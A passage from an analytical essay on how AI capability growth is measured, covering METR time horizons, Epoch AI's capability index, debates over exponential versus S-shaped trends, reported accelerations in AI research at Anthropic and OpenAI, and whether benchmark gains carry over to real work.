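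These experiments used small or partly retrained models because training a frontier model 80 times would cost far too much. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) suggests a mechanism. It studied small models, of up to 410 million parameters, with ten random starting points for each size, and found that abilities appeared abruptly during training when a model learned which earlier tokens to attend to.

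According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, the choice of metric explains some but not all reported leaps, and researchers still don't know which leaps reflect a real change inside the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking whether a leap still appears with a continuous score, with different prompts, and within groups of equally difficult questions.

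Rescaling can make a steep rise look gentle, but it can't remove a gap in the scores. If no model scores between 5% and 25%, no model will fall between the corresponding points on any other scale that keeps the models in the same order. Changing the scale can only make the gap look wider or narrower.

### Raw scores and time horizons

Lewis found a similar relationship between a model's time horizon and its raw score (the share of METR's tasks it completed), which people usually treat as separate measures. The logarithm of the horizon was nearly linear in the raw score, and the horizon roughly doubled with each additional six percentage points.

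The range of METR's tasks helps explain this figure. Tasks in the original suite take people between one second and about 30 hours, a range of nearly 17 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly over these doublings, a model would complete about another 6% of them each time its horizon doubled. A model series that gained six percentage points every four months would therefore show linear growth when charted by score and exponential growth when charted by horizon.

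The relationship between AI success and how long tasks take humans is still an empirical finding, since AI success didn't have to fall on longer tasks. AI success barely fell with task length on the video benchmark that METR rejected.

Lewis suggests that the exponential comes from the people METR timed. The time someone needs for a task may grow exponentially as it gets harder for them. Psychologists find that the logarithms of people's response times roughly follow a bell curve, and that greater ability tends to divide the time by a constant factor. The gap between METR's contractors and its maintainers may be an example.

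Suppose a set of puzzles has grades of difficulty, and each grade takes people three times as long as the one before. If AI systems advance by one grade a year, their time horizon triples every year. The tripling comes from how much longer people take on each grade, while the AI systems themselves advance at a steady rate.

Lewis's explanation shows only that exponential growth in human time doesn't require exponential growth in capability. We would need some reason to think that the grades are equal steps before concluding that capability grows in a straight line, and Lewis accepts that the numbers fit equally well either way.

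He also gives an example that makes it hard to treat the horizon itself as capability. METR measured a 50% horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, a difference of 426 minutes. (METR's January table has a higher figure for Opus 4.5, but it predates the correction to the curve fitting.) If equal differences in minutes were equal differences in capability, this one upgrade would have added more capability than all earlier AI research combined.

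The uncertainty in these horizons weakens this example. On 80% horizons, the step to Opus 4.6 was only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. But the problem recurs whenever a horizon more than doubles. If the horizon doubles every four months, then by this measure AI gains as much in each four months as in its entire previous history. Lewis also calculates that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, whereas on the original version of the ECI it was possibly twice as large.

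### Time as a cost

One reply is that people pay for time, however it relates to ability. At $150 an hour, 293 minutes of work costs about $730 and 719 minutes costs about $1,800. An employer who can hand over the longer job saves more money, and doesn't need to know whether the agent is "twice as capable" in some deeper sense. Lewis agrees that "can do tasks twice as long" is a reasonable candidate for "twice as useful", since employers buy labour by the hour. He also allows that our intuitions could be wrong, because our eyes and ears compress large differences in brightness and loudness.

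This is a good reason to care about the exponential curve in hours, but the savings also depend on how much work comes in long jobs. If nearly all of a company's tasks take under an hour, a rise in the horizon from 12 hours to 24 saves it little, though the company may benefit if agents become more reliable on short tasks. A company that can't easily divide its projects may gain much more. Exponential growth in hours therefore doesn't necessarily mean exponential growth in value.

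### Who keeps up with the frontier

The choice of scale also affects predictions about whether smaller developers will catch up. Fogelson and colleagues compare a frontier developer, whose spending grows exponentially, with a "meek" developer, whose budget stays constant. Shared gains in hardware and methods make effective compute grow exponentially for both, but it grows faster for the frontier developer.

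Let P(C) be a model's performance at effective compute C, and assume that it is a smooth function that never falls as compute grows. If the two developers start at C₀ and their effective compute grows by factors of b and a a year, with b > a > 1, the gap after t years is

P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

Fogelson and colleagues call a metric meek if this gap shrinks to zero in the long run for every such a, b and C₀, and mighty otherwise.

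If a metric has an upper limit and scores on it only rise, the scores must level off. The frontier developer and the one behind it approach the same value at different speeds. The frontier developer reaches it first and can't score any higher, so its measured lead shrinks as the other catches up.

For metrics without a limit, the boundary between meek and mighty is log log C, where C is compute. The logarithms of the two developers' compute are t log b + log C₀ and t log a + log C₀, and the gap between them keeps growing. After a second logarithm, the gap approaches the constant log(log b/log a). An unbounded metric with reasonably regular growth is therefore meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C. The number of nines is mighty because it grows in proportion to log C, and a time horizon that grows as a power of compute is also mighty.

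Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with METR's original trend. They start both developers at GPT-4 in March 2023, let the frontier horizon double every seven months, and estimate that the meek developer moves along the same path at about 55% of the speed. Their published constants give these results:

| Years after March 2023 | Frontier horizon | Meek horizon | Frontier success on a one-hour task | Meek success on a one-hour task |
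|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 0.4 hours | 51% | 29% |
| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | Nearly 100% | 97% |

After ten years, the meek developer has almost caught up when measured by success on a one-hour task, but is further behind than ever when measured by time horizon. Fogelson and colleagues stress that these are stylised estimates, not forecasts. Convergence can also take a long time, since the gap in success rates in the table is wider after four years than after two.

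The paper describes two software engineers who would disagree about which column matters. One checks an agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right more often between checks, so this engineer will eventually find the cheaper model nearly as good. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task at a tolerable error rate and will keep benefiting from the most expensive model.

The choice of measure also affects policy. If the useful measure of a capability has no limit, a few wealthy companies or countries may keep their lead, and export controls on chips could hold a rival back for as long as they last. If the useful measure has a limit, the controls only cause a delay, and many developers will eventually have nearly the same capability. For some dangers, such as helping a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, most of the harm may come from crossing a fixed threshold.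 Fogelson and colleagues warn that many developers could then reach it, even if only frontier developers can today. Other dangers, such as the number of targets an attacker can hit, may have no obvious limit.

The argument depends on smaller developers having access to new methods, which companies may keep secret. It also doesn't cover winner-take-all contests, where a developer with a tiny lead can win the whole contract.

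Measuring the gap between the two developers in years avoids having to choose between these metrics. In the illustration, the meek developer after ten years is where the frontier developer was after five and a half, so it is four and a half years behind. That lag is the same on any scale that ranks the models in the same order, and it grows steadily over time whether the metric is meek or mighty.

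### Exponential or S-shaped

Even people who agree to plot the time horizon in hours can disagree about the shape of the curve. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a curve that levels off fits METR's data at least as well as an exponential one.

Exponential and logistic growth are hard to tell apart early on, because an S-shaped logistic curve is almost exactly exponential well before its midpoint. At the midpoint, called the inflection point, the logistic curve's growth starts to slow, and the exponential that matched its early growth is twice as high.

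METR had tried an S-shaped curve and placed its inflection point far in the future. In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted one to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and placed it in the past, on 6 June 2025. They also proposed an explanation with two components:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base stands for what a model can do without extended reasoning, and reasoning for what developers add by training it to reason. The γs are constants. Each component follows its own S-shaped curve over time. As one levels off, the next can drive growth, so their product can look exponential for years. In the fitted model, the inflection point is November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. Overall progress then levels off unless another breakthrough of similar size arrives.

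The simple S-shaped curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 204 for the two-component model and 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues caution that their two-component model has more adjustable parameters than METR's curve, so the comparison isn't rigorous. They also tested every curve on the data used to fit it, and the fitting methods differed.

This last difference also comes from the choice of scale. Ge and colleagues fitted the simple S-shaped curve by minimising squared errors in the horizon, while METR minimised squared errors in its logarithm. If a curve gives GPT-2 a horizon of 20 seconds instead of two, the squared error, measured in minutes, is only 0.09. An error of just 10% on a 160-minute horizon gives 256. The simple curve therefore had to fit the newest models closely, while errors on the early ones barely affected the fit. In METR's method, a 10% error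 counts equally for every model.

Horizons measured since then are evidence against the simple S-shaped curve. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. In June 2025, this curve's inflection point, the best horizons on TH1.1 were between o3's two hours and GPT-5's 3.6 hours, so the curve should level off at roughly four to seven hours. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, and even the lower end of its interval, 8.5 hours, is above that range.

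The two-component model is harder to judge because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. Doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025 gives only about five hours by July 2026. Mythos was already well above that, so both forecasts seem to have been too low. The second-hand figure for GPT-6 Astra on TH2, about a working week, also shows no sign of a plateau, though one could still come later. Ge and colleagues considered continued exponential growth plausible and wanted to show that the existing forecasts were fragile.

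Measurement could settle this dispute, unlike the choice between hours and their logarithm, because the two curves predict different horizons for the same date.

### Claims that survive a change of scale

A claim about capability is safest if it holds on every scale that keeps the models in the same order. Other claims depend on the scale having equal steps, and some also depend on it having a true zero.

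| Claim | What the scale has to provide |
|---|---|
| Model A is better than model B | Order |
| One developer is nine months behind another | Order |
| The best models have stopped improving entirely | Order |
| This year's gain was larger than last year's | Equal steps |
| Progress is linear, speeding up or levelling off | Equal steps |
| The capability gap between two developers is closing | Equal steps |
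| Capability doubles every seven months | Equal steps and a true zero |

The claim that AI capability is growing exponentially therefore doesn't hold, but the length of task that AI completes half the time may still be growing exponentially, because that length is measured in hours. This narrower claim is also robust to errors in the recorded hours. As METR argues, an error by the same factor on every task leaves the doubling time unchanged. Even if the correct time for each task were the square of the recorded one, growth would still be exponential, with a doubling time half as long. Only a more drastic change, such as replacing each time with its logarithm, would make the growth linear.

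Claims about runaway progress also depend on the scale. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, work out the conditions under which capability would become infinite in a finite time. Their conclusions still hold if the scale's zero or unit changes, but may not hold if one part of the scale is stretched more than another. They therefore fix a scale based on prediction loss and list the choice of capability metric as a limitation.

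The shape of a growth curve depends on the scale used to measure capability. For example, if capability is I = 1/(1 − t), it starts at 1 when t = 0 and becomes infinite at t = 1. On the scale 1 − 1/I, which keeps every level in the same order, the same history is a straight line from 0 to 1.

Forecasts can avoid this problem by naming a task and a date. People who disagree about whether progress is linear or exponential can still agree on what counts as passing a particular test, and on whether an AI system has passed it by the end of 2027.

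## Whether the reported accelerations are real

Many arguments about AI risk depend on whether progress is speeding up, which forecasts about single tasks can't show. Researchers have reported two accelerations. The first began in 2024 and appears in both the ECI and METR's time horizons. The second began in October 2025 and appears mainly in Anthropic's internal data. In either case, the trend could have steepened because the models started improving faster or because the tests changed.

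### The change in 2024

Epoch AI found that the best ECI scores rose about 90% faster after April 2024, at about 15 points a year instead of roughly eight. Time horizons also began growing faster, but the size of the speedup depends on which tasks are used to measure them. METR's January 2026 update gives doubling times for both the original and enlarged task suites.

| Models included | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Growth per year, TH1 | Growth per year, TH1.1 |
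|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6-fold | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10-fold | 17-fold |

The first row hides the difference between the suites, partly because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

The rate since 2023 rose because the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' grew. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while o3's grew by 29% and GPT-5's by 55%. METR tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4 with the old software both times, so only the new tasks and random variation can explain its 35% fall.

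Neither version of GPT-4 counts toward the rate since 2024, but GPT-4o, released in May 2024, does, and its time horizon also fell, from about nine minutes to five. The new software may have mattered as much as the change in tasks, since it lowered GPT-4o's horizon to six minutes on the old tasks alone.

*METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the update, notes that METR's first evidence of a speed-up in 2024 came from only six data points, and treats the new figures as confirmation. That confirmation is fairly weak, because the suites share most of their tasks and METR ran many of the same models on both. Still, the horizon has doubled faster since 2024 on both suites, so it is more certain that growth sped up than how much it did.

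### Sharper tests

Lewis explains the reported 2024 acceleration differently. He argues that both measures bend where hard tests replace easy ones, so their agreement may reflect a shared flaw.

The ECI's acceleration coincides with the first reasoning models, but also with the addition of many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which those models are good at. These benchmarks may have shifted the index toward reasoning and so made the new models look more capable than they are.

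As evidence, Lewis reports that benchmarks released from 2024 onward have about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones, or nearly twice if he removes the penalty on extreme values from the fit. Higher discrimination doesn't speed up the index by itself, because the ECI's equation corrects for it. Lewis treats the increase as a symptom of the shift toward reasoning, but it could also mean that newer tests cover a narrower range of difficulty. He calls his evidence far from conclusive.

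METR's suite also combines two sets of tasks, the SWAA tasks, which take people seconds, and the longer HCAST tasks. When Lewis plotted the share of tasks completed against release date, progress sped up once models passed about 25% of tasks, which is roughly where the SWAA tasks end. He suggests that a long task is like a chain of short ones. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on ten-step tasks rises from 35% to 60%.

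The join can also distort the horizon itself, because METR fits one curve to each agent's results on all the tasks. When Lewis changed Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes, its horizon fell by about 25%. The better results on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

An error of 25% is less than half a doubling. Over two years, a doubling time of 89 days instead of 196 adds about four and a half doublings, or a factor of more than 20. The error is therefore much too small to explain the acceleration, unless it affected the older models far more than it affected Opus 4.6.

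The human times are a more serious problem, because tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them two. The best models' time horizons rose through most of that range between GPT-4o, at about five minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, at about an hour. Some of the measured speed-up could therefore come from a range where a longer horizon takes little extra ability.

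Growth didn't slow again once models' time horizons passed 30 minutes, as it should have if that were the whole explanation. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 320 minutes, which implies a doubling time of 3.7 months. This comparison isn't decisive, because the human completion times for most of the longest tasks are only estimates. If Opus 4.5's horizon were overstated by a factor of 2.2 relative to Sonnet's, the doubling time would be back to seven months. But METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in spring 2026, when the seven-month trend would have reached only about four hours. The error would have to be much larger to explain that gap.

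### Epoch AI's cross-checks

In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for the acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure and checked how well the curves predicted later results, mainly over the following six months.

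For the first three measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best prediction. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine the growth rate precisely. Epoch also checked that companies hadn't made progress look faster by releasing models more often.

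WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. Epoch suggests this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in recent training. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, too few to detect a change reliably. Lewis takes the result as support for his account, because WeirdML is a single benchmark with low discrimination and its tests didn't change.

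Both explanations fit the WeirdML results, so those results don't help much in choosing between them. The agreement among the other three measures is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three consist mostly of programming and mathematics. Epoch warns that its finding may not extend to work that a computer can't easily check. Models probably started improving faster on checkable tasks in 2024, by an uncertain amount, but we don't know whether they did so on other work.

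The speed-up could also be real but temporary. *METR Time Horizons* considers a case in which growth slows in 2026 and returns to doubling every seven months in 2027. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would still leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend predicted.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* describes about 11 weeks of work, from mid-August to late October. METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

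*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes much of the report. Anthropic gave METR internal benchmark scores, records of training compute and efficiency, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. It withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The data include three recent unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

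Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. This judgement draws partly on evidence METR can't publish. It applies to well-specified tasks, so it has the same limitation as the finding for 2024.

METR attributes most of the current speed-up to AI. Its best guess is about 80%, according to Rodriguez, who presented a podcast episode on the report. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR doesn't think they explain why it has lasted. It does think causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

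In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who use the company's most capable internal model estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive on average. METR finds such reports hard to interpret. If people were 12 times as productive at everything that limits progress, we would expect progress to have sped up much more than twofold.

Outsiders can't check most of the argument. METR says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said the redactions protect information that could help other developers go faster. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions and accepts that the redactions make them harder to check.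 He says Anthropic will publish its own analysis. Until then, the 80% rests largely on METR's judgement, though other people can redraw the chart that the 1.9 comes from.

The exact figure matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets it if overall capabilities progress reaches, or is expected by Anthropic to reach, double the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase is plausibly due to AI automating research. In August, Anthropic reported a speed-up of less than twofold. According to Rodriguez, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that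 they had already crossed the threshold.

The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so benchmark scores can't show whether Anthropic is above or below two. Anthropic has since changed its position. Cotra quotes a stock-market filing in which the company says it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Rodriguez reports that in its latest filing the company says it has done so.

### A jump or a steeper line

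Ord suggests that the benchmark scores could instead reflect a one-off jump in ability, because Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run. According to Rodriguez, allowing for such a jump reduces the speed-up to about 1.4-fold. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also suggests that the jump may come from a larger class of model, in which case growth could slow again afterwards. It adds that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would make the jump look larger there than in Epoch AI's independent tests.

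Anthropic's earlier figures give this reading some support. A straight line through its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rises 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only 1.0 point above it, within the margin of error. If Anthropic's whole research process had sped up by then, we might expect its smaller models to have scored clearly above the line too.

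But a jump alone doesn't fit the later data well. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with different groups of models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before fits quite well. Other choices in the analysis matter less. METR repeated its analysis with different statistical methods, benchmarks and models, and Rodriguez reports that almost every version still gave a roughly twofold speed-up. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the test scores were just the part of METR's evidence it was allowed to publish, and never the main reason for its conclusion.

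nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, accepts the steeper line but doubts its cause. OpenAI's models roughly doubled their rate of improvement in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's line bent in late 2025, by about the same factor. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents in 2024 weren't good enough.

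This also weakens the argument from persistence. OpenAI's faster rate lasted too, so a lasting speed-up doesn't have to come from AI doing the research. If Anthropic's rate of progress rose only once, it will stay at about its present level. If better models keep making research faster, the rate will keep rising, and Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year.

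### Why the public trend can stay straight

Epoch AI's index of public models has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, without accelerating again. This is consistent with METR's result, because Epoch tracks the best model from any company, while METR's trend line covers only one company's models.

Suppose the best public models improve by 14 points a year, and a company seven points behind them starts to improve by 28. It catches up in six months, during which the record score keeps rising at the same rate as before. nostalgebraist thinks this is roughly what happened when Anthropic overtook OpenAI, much as OpenAI had earlier overtaken others. METR also found that Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when measured against other companies' models, and suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up or that its rivals had tuned their models more closely to the tests.

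Unreleased models probably account for less of the difference. thezvi notes that the recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Two of the internal models have the same dates as public ones in METR's chart, and dprkay finds that the internal models are only 1.6 to 1.7 points ahead, or about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's current rate.

The choice of benchmarks may also account for some of the reported acceleration. Rodriguez reports that growth in AI's mathematics scores hasn't sped up much, so an index with more mathematics would show a smaller acceleration.

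Anthropic's catching up can explain a straight public trend only until Anthropic takes the lead. After that, the record has to rise at Anthropic's pace. If points on the two indices are worth about the same and Anthropic keeps gaining about 29 points a year, it would be about seven points above the old public trend within six months of taking the lead.

### How soon an acceleration would show

Epoch AI tested its method in simulations with synthetic data, where it reliably detected a twofold speed-up within two to three months.

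If scores rise 14 points a year, doubling that rate adds only about 3.5 points over three months. That is roughly the width of the 90% interval around o3's score, so detecting the change that quickly depends on several new models coming out in that time with results on many benchmarks, but the newest models usually have the fewest results.

The simulation also assumes that the acceleration starts at a single moment. Epoch acknowledges that a real one might build up gradually, as we would expect if AI took over research a little at a time. Some other changes would look like an acceleration under this method. If developers begin to train for particular benchmarks, or new tests happen to suit the newest models, scores can rise faster without any wider improvement.

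Anthropic's record suggests that two to three months is optimistic. METR puts the start of the speed-up in October 2025, but Anthropic was still fitting one straight line through models up to Opus 4.6, which came out four months later.

### What would settle it

The most useful way to check the reported 2024 acceleration would be to run old and new models on one fixed, private set of tasks, using the same software throughout. The tasks would have to range from very easy to very hard and include work other than coding and mathematics. If the results still show an acceleration in 2024, changes in the tests can't be the cause. The set would eventually saturate, but it only needs to cover models from a few years before and after the acceleration.

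Researchers could start by running more models from 2023 on WeirdML. This would give a longer record from before the reasoning models, which Epoch needs to tell whether the trend is steady or only looks steady because there is too little data. METR could extend its own record by re-running more of its older models on its newer suites, where those models are still available.

Comparing Anthropic models of the same size would help to show whether their capabilities jumped once or are now growing faster. Revenue gives a rough outside check. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests watching whether Anthropic's revenue keeps growing about tenfold a year once the company earns most of the industry's revenue, or slows to OpenAI's rate because it has no more market share to take.

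The cause of the speed-up is harder to establish than the speed-up itself, but OpenAI's models offer a test because OpenAI also has capable coding agents. If such agents doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI's progress should accelerate a second time, but if Anthropic was only late to reasoning training, OpenAI's pace should hold steady. The evidence so far is ambiguous. OpenAI gained about 11 points a year on the ECI from o1 to GPT-5 and about 16 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. That increase is well short of a doubling, and each rate depends on just two scores.

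## Whether growth on tests carries over to real work

The evidence for both accelerations comes mainly from tasks that a computer can score, but much of what people do at work can't be scored automatically. Colleagues have to judge whether a research proposal or a product plan is any good, and they may not find out for months. If AI improves more slowly at such work, a time-horizon chart could be accurate for METR's tasks and still mislead people about their own jobs.

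AI may improve faster on tests than at real work, because the abilities researchers can most easily test are also the ones developers can most easily train. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions and so requires an easy way to recognise them. Researchers need the same to build a benchmark. Epoch AI notes that programming and mathematics meet this requirement, which makes them natural targets for this kind of training.

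### METR's tasks and ordinary work

Kwa and colleagues name five differences between real tasks and those in METR's original suite. A program scores every task in the suite, which leaves little room for open-ended problems or value judgements. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with other agents. It rarely has to make good use of a limited resource, and a single mistake seldom ruins the attempt. The environment changes little unless the agent changes it. By contrast, an engineer updating a shop's payment system may have colleagues editing the same code and may risk charging thousands of customers twice.

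They also rated the tasks that take people a minute or longer on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But success rates rose at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks, which suggests that messiness reduces success rates without slowing their improvement.

Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by an early version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did this in only two. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, though the tasks it failed were harder than the ones GPT-4 failed. Agents still seemed to struggle when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information they hadn't been given.

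Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks these problems leave the chart almost meaningless. No model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks, and Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result. He also objects to the human timings and suspects that models had memorised some of the answers. About 34% of the tasks in METR's HCAST set have public solutions. Witkin traced 35 of the task families that METR used and found public solutions for 11 and public tasks for another ten.

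The 30% figure is a good argument against reading a time horizon as the length of job an agent can take over. It is a weaker argument against the trend, because a low success rate can still be rising quickly, and the figure describes models from 2025 and earlier. On METR's few private coding problems, whose answers agents could not have memorised, they did about as well as the contractors' times would predict.

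Witkin's point about realism is harder to answer. Kwa and colleagues compared messier tasks with cleaner ones, but a program scored both groups, so the comparison can't show how quickly AI improves at work that no program can score. They accept that growth could be meaningfully slower on the tasks in a software engineer's job.

### Tasks that need judgment

According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents at AI companies completed projects that would take experts days or weeks in areas where progress is easy to verify, such as finding security flaws or rewriting an existing program. They were much weaker when they needed strategic judgment or had to anticipate an opponent.

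In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues tested models' judgment directly. According to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

In the same account, METR says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". This can be consistent with the finding that no design was useful if a design can clear METR's bar without being good enough for its staff to want to use it. On that reading, models have improved at this work but have not yet produced anything METR needs.

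These grades only rank the models, so we can't calculate a growth rate from them. The results show that models are weaker at judgment than at coding, but not whether their judgment is improving more slowly. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

When METR (2026) evaluated Opus 5.5 in September, one of its five tests used a dataset of conceptual arguments that already had ratings. If the ratings come from people, a model scores well by agreeing with the raters. This works while models have worse judgment than the raters. A model with better judgment would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them, so the test could stop measuring progress at about human level.

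### Success rates inside OpenAI

AI companies can also look at how often agents succeed at the work staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of 18 November 2026 reports how often coding agents completed research tasks on their own.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI estimates how long a person would have needed for each task, then groups the tasks by length and estimates how often agents finished them without human help. The tasks are whatever researchers chose to delegate, rather than a fixed set like METR's, so a change in the success rate can come from changes in the agents or in what researchers delegate.

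The rates below vary widely with the kind of work. Three come from OpenAI, and the other two come from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
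| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

Writing code ranks near the bottom of this table, which is surprising if we expect agents to do best where a program can check the result. A program can often check serving code, but the code must also fit into a large system that other people keep changing, which is one of the differences Kwa and colleagues named. The low rate for building evaluation environments fits better with METR's finding about evaluation design.

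With rates this uneven, the overall success rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Suppose researchers at first delegate only serving code, where agents succeed 25% of the time, and later switch two-fifths of their requests to monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time. The overall rate rises to about 47%, although the agents haven't improved at either job. Such a large shift within a single range of task lengths seems unlikely to explain the whole rise at OpenAI, but the company warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of it.

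The mix of tasks could also hide progress. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), each researcher ran 11 times as much agent work in October as in May, and two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once during peak use. When starting another agent takes little effort, it makes sense to try tasks that will probably fail. Researchers who try more of these tasks will lower the success rate even as the agents get better.

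Interviews with OpenAI's staff cover work whose duration is hard to measure, such as coming up with the main ideas for a new model. Researchers who worked on pre-training credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These are a few people's recollections, but they suggest that in at least one area, agents have begun to contribute to work that relies heavily on judgment.

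### Naam's comparison with the charts

Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that company data contradict the time-horizon charts. He puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes for work inside Google and 16 minutes for work inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in the agents' tools.

METR's chart reached an 80% horizon of four hours with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Naam estimates where the chart would stand now using a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points on the ECI. His estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly than the trend from June to October, so he expects the gap to keep widening.

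The horizons in this comparison have different definitions.

| | METR's suites | OpenAI's internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | A set that every model attempts | Whatever researchers delegate |
| Human time | Measured or estimated for skilled people new to the project | Estimated for tasks from the company's own research |
| Instructions | Written so that the task can stand alone | Sometimes ambiguous or impossible to follow |
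| Success | Nearly always a pass mark that a program can check | Estimated completion without human help |

The difference in human times could account for much of the gap. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, we should first divide METR's horizons by something like the five- to 18-fold difference between its contractors and its maintainers. That would shrink the 33-fold gap to between two- and sevenfold. Naam allows for this difference with a factor of up to ten, which would leave a gap of about threefold.

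The conversion from the ECI adds more uncertainty. Thirty-three times 16 minutes is almost nine hours, more than twice the longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam describes. If the ECI rule is off by five points for the newest models, the true gap is half or twice the estimate.

Even a 33-fold gap between tests and real work would soon matter little if it stayed constant. It equals about five doublings, so with a doubling time of four months, real work would follow the same curve about 20 months later. Slower growth on real work would matter far more, because the delay would keep getting longer.

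### Growth in reliable and unreliable work

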